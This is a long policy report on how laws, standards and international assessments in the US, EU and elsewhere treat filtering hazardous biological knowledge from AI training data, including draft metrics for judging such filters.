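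The appendix also sorts biological tasks by how much legitimate use they have. Literature review and experiment planning have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. Laboratory help and the synthesis of biological agents are useful but could cause serious harm. Spreading an agent, or evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, is predominantly harmful. The institute uses these categories to suggest access rules, but a developer could also use them to design a filter. Removing only documents on the predominantly harmful tasks would take little away from researchers, but it would leave in most of the laboratory knowledge that an attacker would need first.

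The draft's sections on testing contain the most useful advice for assessing a filter. Developers should try to get the best performance they can out of a model, including by fine-tuning it and giving it tools, and should consider attackers with every level of access, up to the weights. The biological appendix adds retrieval systems, which look up documents and pass them to the model. These tests are much harder to pass than a quiz on what the model remembers, and a filter that passed them would be valuable.

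A separate appendix on cyberattacks suggests measures including refusal training, monitoring of user accounts, early access for defenders and visible marks on AI-generated video. Its discussion of how to handle dual-use skills does not mention filtering. That omission looks reasonable in hindsight, given the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Comments and the missing final version

The second draft responded to feedback from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The agency says the main changes include more attention to open models and more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

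A developer can use marginal risk to argue against filtering hazardous data, since attackers can already download an equally capable model. But every developer can make the same argument about every other developer's model.

Some published comments concerned other matters. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, address networks of AI agents and add a way to report incidents. The software industry association SIIA supported the general approach. In *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit From Refinements*, Abbate and Lekas called the first draft an important step towards voluntary best practices. An industry group is likely to be much less supportive if those practices become compulsory.

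Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Both drafts relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes its new role as helping to develop guidelines and voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISI could therefore find that a filtered model still retains too much knowledge about pathogens. But its stated role centres on security and testing, and it doesn't seem to have issued any filtering advice to replace the draft.

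### Open weights and the 2026 federal review

Federal policy on open-weight models has mostly addressed whether to restrict their release, rather than what data they are trained on. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and act if the evidence justified it.

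The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Its biosecurity measures centred on screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing advanced models for national security risks. Both measures apply after a model has learned from its training data.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. They presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

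Outsiders therefore rely mostly on unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and that officials want the model to be as close to launch-ready as possible. That is too late to start filtering, but reviewers could still test whether an existing filter had worked.

The review also focuses on hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review's completion to the incidents a few weeks earlier in which AI agents broke into companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the review applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting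 plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also report that open models are exempt.

This is close to the opposite of the focus on biology and open weights that a filtering policy would need. Nolan adds that the exemption appears to leave out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Some smaller open-source developers are unhappy to be exempt, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

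### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help in creating a CBRN weapon.

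The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and several other subjects. A developer must also publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and supported languages. Neither the framework nor the report has to cover training data. The law refers to data when it defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set. A different California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe how they clean their data.

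SB 53 can still lead a company to disclose a filter publicly. If a company relies on filtering to keep a model below its biological threshold, it should describe the filter as one of its mitigations, though it may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. A company that relies on refusal training can describe that instead, and the law doesn't require it to address whether the training would still work after the weights are released.

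New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation.

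Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. The duties in New York and Illinois don't include filtering either, but the audits could affect developers that claim to filter. If auditors can examine the measures in a developer's framework, they could ask for the filter's records and for tests of the trained model.

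### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards. Nolan quotes Trahan as arguing that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

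The main provisions of these proposals would work roughly like an outcome standard and don't prescribe filtering. A developer might well filter its data to get an open-weight model approved, especially if the regulator tested the model with its other safeguards removed.

Government evaluators inside a company could in principle inspect a filter before training began, which neither a pre-release review nor a published framework allows. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That gives them less reason to filter, because a filter mainly protects against deliberate misuse.

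Some other proposals would increase the amount of biological data available for training. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill, S. 4069, that would direct NIST to develop standards for making certain biological datasets ready for AI models. This need not conflict with filtering, since most biological data is harmless, but the standards could usefully specify which data to leave out. Any introduced bill that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027.

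### How voluntary advice can gain legal weight

The federal government can make a voluntary practice a condition of funding, as it has with synthetic DNA. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, developed a common method for checking orders and customers, and federal research requirements later drew on it. On 5 November 2026 the White House went further, requiring everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers. NIST will write the screening standards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models.

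An agency could do the same with AI by refusing to buy models whose developers don't filter hazardous data. A July 2025 executive order already uses federal procurement to shape models in another way, by requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Using procurement to require hazard filtering is still conjecture. The requirement would be awkward for agencies that work on biodefence, which need models trained on information about pathogens. It would also have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the government.

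The federal review is voluntary, but Ramkumar reports that executives think skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the review a "de facto licensing regime". There is no public sign that reviewers ask about training data, but if they did, closed-model developers would probably feel they had to answer.

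Someone harmed by an attack could also sue the developer of the model that helped the attacker for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts generally accept industry custom and voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most tugboat owners did not supply radios at the time.

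A claimant could point to NIST's drafts and the industry's statements. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that methods for limiting a model's knowledge are common for language models and increasingly common for biological tools, particularly through data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering also takes little compute.

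The developer could fairly point out that NIST's guidance is an unfinished draft and says other practices may achieve the same objectives. Causation would be even harder for the claimant to prove, because a filter might not have prevented the attack if the attacker could easily have restored the missing knowledge. The claim would be strongest if the attacker was a novice who used an open-weight model as downloaded. All of this is conjecture, since no known American ruling treats a failure to filter hazardous data as negligence.

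Texas offers a firmer example of a voluntary document with legal effect. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that find and address their own violations, provided they substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The profile is separate from NIST's misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, and the law mainly concerns matters such as discrimination and manipulation. But if NIST finalises the misuse guidance, legislators could refer to it in a similar way.

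Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, or that makes a materially false statement about doing so. For example, if a company's framework says that it removes documents on enhancing pathogens before training every model, skipping that step would break the law, even though SB 53 doesn't require such filtering. The company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

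This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. A developer that promises a specific filter, with a target for how much hazardous material it catches, takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids. A prosecutor would find it very hard to disprove OpenAI's statement in its EU summary that training text was "filtered for quality and safety". SB 53 also requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices, so a finished NIST guideline on filtering would at least make vague promises harder to defend.

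## Data governance and data quality standards

Technical standards are documents in which companies, researchers and national bodies agree on how to do something. They are voluntary, but laws, auditors and contracts can give them force. Several standards and codes cover the data used to train AI models. None requires developers to remove hazardous knowledge, and their definitions of good data make such a requirement awkward to add.

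### How a standard gains legal effect

In the EU, the European Commission first asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a particular legal duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, they draft the text, open it to an enquiry and hold a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the result and may publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after that publication. A regulator must then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal duty, unless it has evidence that the company does not.

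The presumption of conformity applies only to duties the standard covers. If a dataset standard has no clause on hazards, following it does not protect a company from the charge that it ignored them. Companies may also comply in other ways, so a harmonised standard on filtering would make filtering the safest way to comply, but not compulsory.

Such a standard could apply to general-purpose models. Article 40 of the AI Act (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu) extends the presumption of conformity to their providers, including for the duties on systemic risk. "Common specifications" written by the Commission can have the same effect under Article 41 (*Article 41*, European Commission). But the Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems and describes the standards as technology-neutral and performance-based.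 A limit on what a model can do would fit that description better than a requirement to filter hazardous data.

The EU's Code of Practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. It also removes the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU.

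Certification works through the market. An outside auditor checks a company against a standard, and customers may insist on seeing the certificate. A certification scheme can be stricter than the standard it is based on. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) point out in the NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that a scheme can turn a standard's recommendation into a requirement.

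A contract can bind a supplier to a standard. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly advises companies that use an outside provider to ensure that the provider follows the code. This approach works poorly for open-weight models, because developers usually make no contractual promises about the training data to people who download the weights.

### What the documents cover

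The table shows whom each document addresses and what its status was in the second half of 2026. The status of the European and international standards comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

| Document | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
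| prEN 18284, on dataset quality | Anyone who adopts it; written to support Article 10 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality | Anyone who adopts it | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | Anyone who adopts it | Published in 2023; open to certification |
| NIST AI 300-1, on documentation | Anyone who adopts it | Public draft, July 2026 |
| UK code on the cyber security of AI | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary; published in January 2025 |

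Article 10 of the AI Act is the only one of these that is law. It covers high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or safety components in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its current text. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". Providers must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify data shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act.

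A lawyer could argue that hazardous text is one of those shortcomings, because Article 9 requires providers to estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. However, its duty to adopt risk management measures refers to the risks of using the system as intended. The argument would also apply to few of the systems that matter, because a recruitment tool is high-risk but has no use for virology, and a general-purpose model with extensive knowledge of virology is not high-risk in itself.

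The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the supporting standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products. The legislators also moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias out of Article 10 and extended them to other AI systems and models, but neither this change nor the postponement concerns hazardous knowledge.

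The amendment also contains two new prohibitions that relate more closely to filtering. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably and repeatably produce such material, its provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "data cleaning" first among possible safeguards, and consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

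Legislators could write a similar rule for weapons knowledge, but they would need to change the phrase "without significant technical modification", which limits the foreseeable ways around their safeguards that providers have to consider. A fine-tuning attack might well count as a significant modification, and it is the main attack that filtering an open-weight model is meant to resist.

CEN and CENELEC's dataset standard, prEN 18284, is meant to give Article 10 practical detail. It will define metrics for characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Davenport (2025), who leads the responsible working group, outlined a June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The outline has sections on poisoned data and on reducing bias, but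 none on dangerous knowledge. An authentic paper on a pathogen would not count as poisoned, because nobody has tampered with it.

Davenport also explains why the group had not tried to standardise the rules on sensitive personal data. These rules were a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the group had little earlier practice or expertise to rely on. For example, it did not know how to standardise the phrase "strictly necessary". A committee asked to standardise "unreasonably hazardous" would have much the same problem.

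In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They adopted a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). A hazard clause would fit more naturally in the separate draft on AI risk management, prEN 18228, than in the dataset standard.

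Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259, a series from the two main international standards organisations, defines measures of data quality. It became a European standard in May 2025, but that status does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. The contents page of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists 23 quality characteristics, among them accuracy, completeness, credibility, diversity and representativeness. None concerns dangerous knowledge. The closest is compliance, meaning whether data follow the applicable rules, and it could cover hazardous documents only if a separate law banned them.

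Part 3 would be easier to adapt because it deals with managing data quality rather than measuring it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) describes Part 3 as a set of requirements for a quality management process, without detailed methods or metrics. A company could make hazard removal one of its quality objectives and use the process to track it.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI activities as a whole. Its suggested controls cover how the organisation acquires data, checks their quality, records their origin and prepares them for use. The organisation chooses controls according to its own risk assessment and has to justify leaving any out. A developer worried about biological misuse could add a data filter as an extra control, and an auditor could check whether the developer ran it. Another developer could decide that it needed no filter and receive the same certificate,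 because the certificate covers the management system rather than any particular model.

The NIST draft, which grew out of NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), covers documentation that developers publish about datasets and models. The draft's default template for datasets has a field on preprocessing, which lists "filtering of undesired or prohibited content" as an example. "Undesired" is broader than "illegal", so filtering out lawful virology papers would fit here, though it would not fit in the mandatory field on content removal in the EU's public summary. But Amironesei and Dunietz only recommend filling in the preprocessing field, so a developer could leave it blank and still claim to conform.

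The draft also allows any interested party to write a "profile", an adapted version of the template for a particular use or level of risk. A profile can add fields and make recommended ones compulsory. A biosecurity group could therefore write one that requires developers to state which hazardous subjects they filtered and how they tested the result. Developers could still answer that they had filtered nothing. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and then planned to submit a final version to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). The intended recipient is the international committee that produced ISO/IEC 5259, which could reject or change the proposal.

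The UK code is designed to protect AI systems from attackers rather than to protect the public from hazardous information a model has learned. Its instruction to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data is therefore not a requirement to filter out hazardous material, although the wording could describe one. The code's most useful provision for such filtering says that developers must document where public training data came from, and should include the web address and the date they obtained it. These records are meant for tracing poisoned data, but they would also help a developer find out whether the corpus included a paper that experts later judged dangerous. The UK government planned to turn the code into a global standard through ETSI, another European standards organisation, which published a technical specification based on it in April 2025.

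### Why a dangerous document can be good data

Data quality standards mostly treat quality as fitness for the intended use. The features that make a hazardous document good data are often the ones that make it useful to an attacker. For example, a careful paper on how a virus escapes vaccine immunity would score well for accuracy, credibility and traceability. Garbling its method would make it both less accurate and less dangerous.

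Removing the paper also makes the corpus less complete, although the effect may be too small to measure. If 5,000 documents in a corpus of 500 million are hazardous, removing them all shrinks the corpus by 0.001%. Under a standard that measured completeness across the whole corpus, filtering would barely lower the developer's score, but it would not raise it either. The loss could be much larger within virology, where the same documents might make up a large share of the specialist literature. A company building a diagnostic tool on a filtered model might then find a gap that matters for its purpose.

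The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" can justify some filtering. A bank's customer service assistant does not need virology, so removing it makes the data more relevant. This reasoning does not work for a general-purpose model, because its developer may want to help vaccine researchers, who need some of the same papers as an attacker. Those papers remain relevant to vaccines even if the developer declares that weapons are not an intended use.

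Data quality standards can include characteristics that protect outsiders, such as identifiability in ISO/IEC 5259-2, which concerns whether data can identify people. A reviewer can often see that a record contains someone's name and address, but it is much harder to judge how much a single paper would help an attacker, because that depends on what else the model learns and what the attacker can find elsewhere.

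### A hazard requirement written as a standard

A committee could still try to add hazard as a data quality characteristic. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the final draft of Part 2, says users can extend or modify its quality models. An annex covers how to design new measures. Each measure needs a defined property and a method for quantifying it.

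Suppose the committee calls the new characteristic "biological hazard content" and defines it as the extent to which a corpus contains text that would materially help someone make or spread a biological weapon. It could then write three measures:

- Miss rate = A ÷ B, where B is the number of known hazardous documents that an assessor adds to a copy of the corpus and A is the number left after filtering.
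- Over-removal rate = C ÷ D, where D is the number of harmless biology documents in a labelled sample and C is the number that the filter removes.
- Knowledge reduction = (U − F) ÷ (U − G), where U and F are the test scores of matching models trained on unfiltered and filtered data, and G is the score from guessing.

The committee might set a target miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. If the assessor added 1,000 documents, the filter could miss at most 38. Fifty misses would be too many, because a filter with a true miss rate slightly above 5% would often get that result by chance. The committee might also set a maximum over-removal rate of 10% and a minimum knowledge reduction of 90%.

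The last figure would be hard to meet. Chen and colleagues' filter achieved a knowledge reduction of about 33% (2.9 ÷ 8.7). Whether a filter passes could also depend on the choice of test. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would reach the target only on the harder version of the paper's biology test, where they scored no better than chance.

| Part of the requirement | What a committee could write today | What is missing |
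|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | A definition in words | An agreed line between hazardous and ordinary biology |
| Miss rate | The formula, sample size and confidence level | A shared set of realistic hazardous documents |
| Over-removal rate | The formula and sampling method | Agreed labels for borderline papers |
| Knowledge reduction | The formula and rules for a fair comparison | An agreed test, and an affordable method for very large models |
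| Target values | Provisional figures | Evidence linking any figure to a level of risk |
| Evidence | Filter version, removal logs, reviewers' qualifications and test results | Little, apart from rules on who may see sensitive records |

A standard normally describes its test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, but publishing the shared set of documents would show attackers which material to read. A government laboratory or another trusted body would have to hold the documents and run the test for developers.

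Choosing target values is a more basic problem. Nobody knows whether even a 5% miss rate would leave enough documents to help an attacker, and the answer probably depends on the size of the model and the hazard. The requirement also leaves out durability, meaning how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge. Researchers have measured this in training steps, tokens, computing power and dollars, using different attacks on different models, and there is no agreed test that a committee could adopt.

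A process rule would be easier to write now. It could require developers to list the hazardous subjects they considered, filter for them or explain why not, record how much data they removed, and test the finished model. Such a rule would fit ISO/IEC 42001 or the draft standard on risk management, and an auditor could check compliance without an agreed limit on how much hazardous data a filter may miss. A developer could still comply by defining the hazard so narrowly that its filter removed almost nothing.

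## International assessments, voluntary codes and safety institutes

Setting a target for filtering requires an agreed account of the evidence, and the International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to one. The report describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but expresses less confidence in how well it protects open-weight models in practice. Voluntary texts from the UK and the G7 are older and leave decisions about filtering to developers.

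### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. The writing team makes no policy recommendations and does not speak for the governments involved.

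The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, seven months before *Deep Ignorance*, so it could not draw on the most detailed test of filtering in open-weight models. The first interim update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered new capabilities and risks in October, and a second covered safeguards in November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, put the removal of harmful pretraining data first among the training methods they discussed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, published in February, also puts filtering first among the methods for building safer models.

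| Subject | November 2025 update | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| General judgement | Such techniques "show promise" | "An effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities" |
| Works better on | Complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons | Broad domains of knowledge |
| Works less well on | Simpler behaviour, such as offensive text | Narrower behaviours |
| Practical limits | Very large datasets; loss of commercially useful abilities | Cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality, many languages, cultural bias, dependence on context |
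| Open-weight models | Filtering may prevent misuse more robustly, but mitigations overall are immature | Ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than later defences, but real-world effect uncertain |

The general judgement became firmer in three months, but both documents base their claims about open-weight models on the same study, *Deep Ignorance*. The 2026 edition gives the tenfold figure without mentioning that the models had only 6.9 billion parameters. For the general claim, it cites four other studies, at least one of which is about image generators trained on pictures of nudity and has nothing to do with weapons. The edition's list of key developments since January 2025 doesn't include filtering.

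The two descriptions of where filtering works best differ slightly, and the difference matters for cyberattack. The November wording might suggest that a filter would work well on hacking, because hacking is complex, while Bengio and colleagues also used coding as their example of a trade-off, because the skills that make a model valuable to programmers can help an attacker. Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came eight months after the 2026 edition, fit the trade-off better.

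The longer list of limits in the 2026 edition is useful for drafting rules. A blocklist of English terms would miss a laboratory protocol written in Russian. Whether a document is harmful also depends on its context, so two competent reviewers could label it differently. A rule requiring developers to remove all "harmful" text would therefore be hard to apply consistently, even with a good classifier.

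The assessment identifies the real-world performance of safeguards for open-weight models as a key evidence gap, and notes that large developers have begun to use such safeguards. For example, OpenAI applied some of them to its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and reported that the models stayed below its high-capability thresholds even after hostile fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the models might have stayed below the thresholds without filtering. Only a comparison with unfiltered versions could show whether filtering was responsible.

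### The UK's 2023 list of practices

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* five days before the 2023 summit. It describes nine processes, six of which leading companies had already committed to that July. Filtering falls under "Data input controls and audits", one of two processes that the government added to those six because it thought further measures would probably be necessary.

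The government recommends that developers audit data before training on it, looking for information about making weapons, among other things. Classifiers can screen large volumes of data, while people check the results and biosecurity experts help spot material that others would miss. The audit should cover pretraining data and fine-tuning data, including datasets that customers supply to adapt a model. Developers should then remove harmful data "where appropriate" and document what the audit found.

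These audits would inform a risk assessment done before development, when there is no model to test. As in NIST's later drafts, the developer would still have time to filter the data. The government suggests that the amount and variety of data are simple, reliable predictors of risk, which a developer could use when a more targeted search is impractical.

The government also warns in the paper that a system may work out or discover information that its developer excluded, and that this becomes more likely as models get better at generalising. It therefore describes data curation as an additional layer of defence alongside fine-tuning and content filters. This advice is less helpful for open-weight models, because users can remove the other layers.

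The government also suggests that developers could train a model on labelled harmful content so that it learns to refuse related requests. A developer who followed both this suggestion and the one to filter pretraining data would keep hazardous documents out of pretraining but store them securely for refusal training. The model might then learn some of the knowledge that the filter had kept out, depending on how much detail the training examples contained.

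The government proposes two ways to let auditors check the data without exposing trade secrets. Developers could give them privacy-preserving access or a synthetic dataset with sensitive information removed. Only the first would work well for hazard filtering, because if the developer has removed dangerous text from the synthetic dataset, an auditor can't tell whether that text was in the real corpus.

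The government describes the paper as a "potential menu" for a small number of leading companies and says it is not mandating any particular combination of measures. It also accepts that some measures may turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

### The G7 code and the reports under it

The G7 countries released a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that same week, under the Hiroshima AI Process. The action on data, the last of eleven, covers managing data quality to reduce harmful bias, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. CBRN risks come under the first action, on identifying and reducing risks throughout a model's life. A developer could filter out pathogen research as part of that action, but the code doesn't recommend it.

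Developers can use a voluntary OECD reporting framework to describe how they follow the code. In their November update, Bengio and colleagues summarise an OECD analysis of the 20 organisations taking part. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement when managing risk. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

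These findings concern risk management in general, but the same weakness would make a report about filtering hard to use. A company could state that it filters for safety, as OpenAI does in its EU summaries, without describing the filter or testing the trained model. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

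### Safety institutes and the Singapore Consensus

National safety institutes mostly work with finished models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards. These tests could show that a data filter had failed, but usually too late to fix it.

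Staff at the UK institute also wrote a paper on filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, with researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. It is useful for a public body to do this research because the largest developers have published little about their own filters.

Institutes from several countries also help to set research priorities through the Singapore Consensus. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with priorities from the UK institute, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry, among others.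 Both documents can influence what researchers study and what funders support, but they set no requirements for developers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes unsolved problems in data filtering. Filters need to be cheaper, remove fewer harmless documents and miss fewer hazardous ones, but improving one of these often makes another worse. Researchers also need to find out whether removing data on one subject harms a model's abilities in another.

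Regulators most need to know whether a model can develop a dangerous capability from harmless data. If it can, a developer could remove every hazardous document and still produce a dangerous model. The paper calls for experiments on how much harmless data this would take and how that amount changes as models get larger.

These international documents are not fully independent of one another. The first Singapore Consensus drew on the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio and Stephen Casper contributed to both. Casper is also a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, and the institute that helped produce that study helps run the safety report's secretariat. These ties are not improper, and outside experts review the report. But a regulator who finds filtering endorsed in several of these documents should check how many separate experiments support the endorsements, since there may be only one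 for open-weight text models.

### What experts thought in 2024

Before most of this evidence existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed experts on 27 possible measures, including data measures, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They invited 303 specialists, and 76 replied. The respondents rated how effective each measure would be against four kinds of risk, then picked the ten they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that the law required every measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them.

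| Risk | Agreed that data curation would be effective | Rank among 27 measures |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN and other serious risks to public health and safety | 71% | 13th |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 66% | 9th |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 51% | 23rd |
| Harm to democratic processes | 41% | 23rd |

For CBRN risks, respondents preferred incident reporting and the sharing of security information (91%), independent audits before release (87%), risk assessments before release (86%) and filters on a model's inputs and outputs (84%). Data curation did better than unlearning, at 50%. Only a third of respondents included data curation in their ten best measures, compared with 64% for independent audits. Uuk and colleagues did not include it among the eight measures they recommended as priorities.

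"Data curation" is also a broader term than hazard filtering. In the ratings for bias, 47% of respondents strongly agreed that data curation would be effective, a higher share than for any other measure. Many of them were probably thinking of more balanced datasets, which would not keep pathogen research out of a model.

The ranking is of little use for judging open-weight models. Uuk and colleagues asked about the largest general-purpose models, and three of their four examples (GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5) were closed. Input and output filters deserve their high rank only for closed models.

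The sample is also limited, with only 12 respondents who specialised in CBRN risks and under 8% who worked in industry, where people are more likely to know what filtering costs. In written comments, experts said that filtering is labour-intensive and could damage a model's overall capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* has since weakened both objections for biology, with a filter that took little compute to run and caused no apparent loss on general tests. The survey is therefore better evidence of opinion in 2024 than of how a similar group would rank filtering now.

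### How an assessment can become an expectation

Documents like these can influence regulation without being binding. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, refers to the state of the art, and the AI Office could consult the International AI Safety Report to judge what that is. The office could find there that filtering is effective against some capabilities, and ask a provider why it published a model's weights without filtering the training data. Other providers might then start filtering to avoid the same question, and as the practice spread, the AI Office would gradually have more reason to expect it of everyone.

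The overlap in people makes this more likely. Bengio chaired the report and helped write the Code's safety chapter, and a member of the AI Office contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But so far, the governance frameworks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, including the Code, have focused mainly on transparency, model evaluations and incident reporting.

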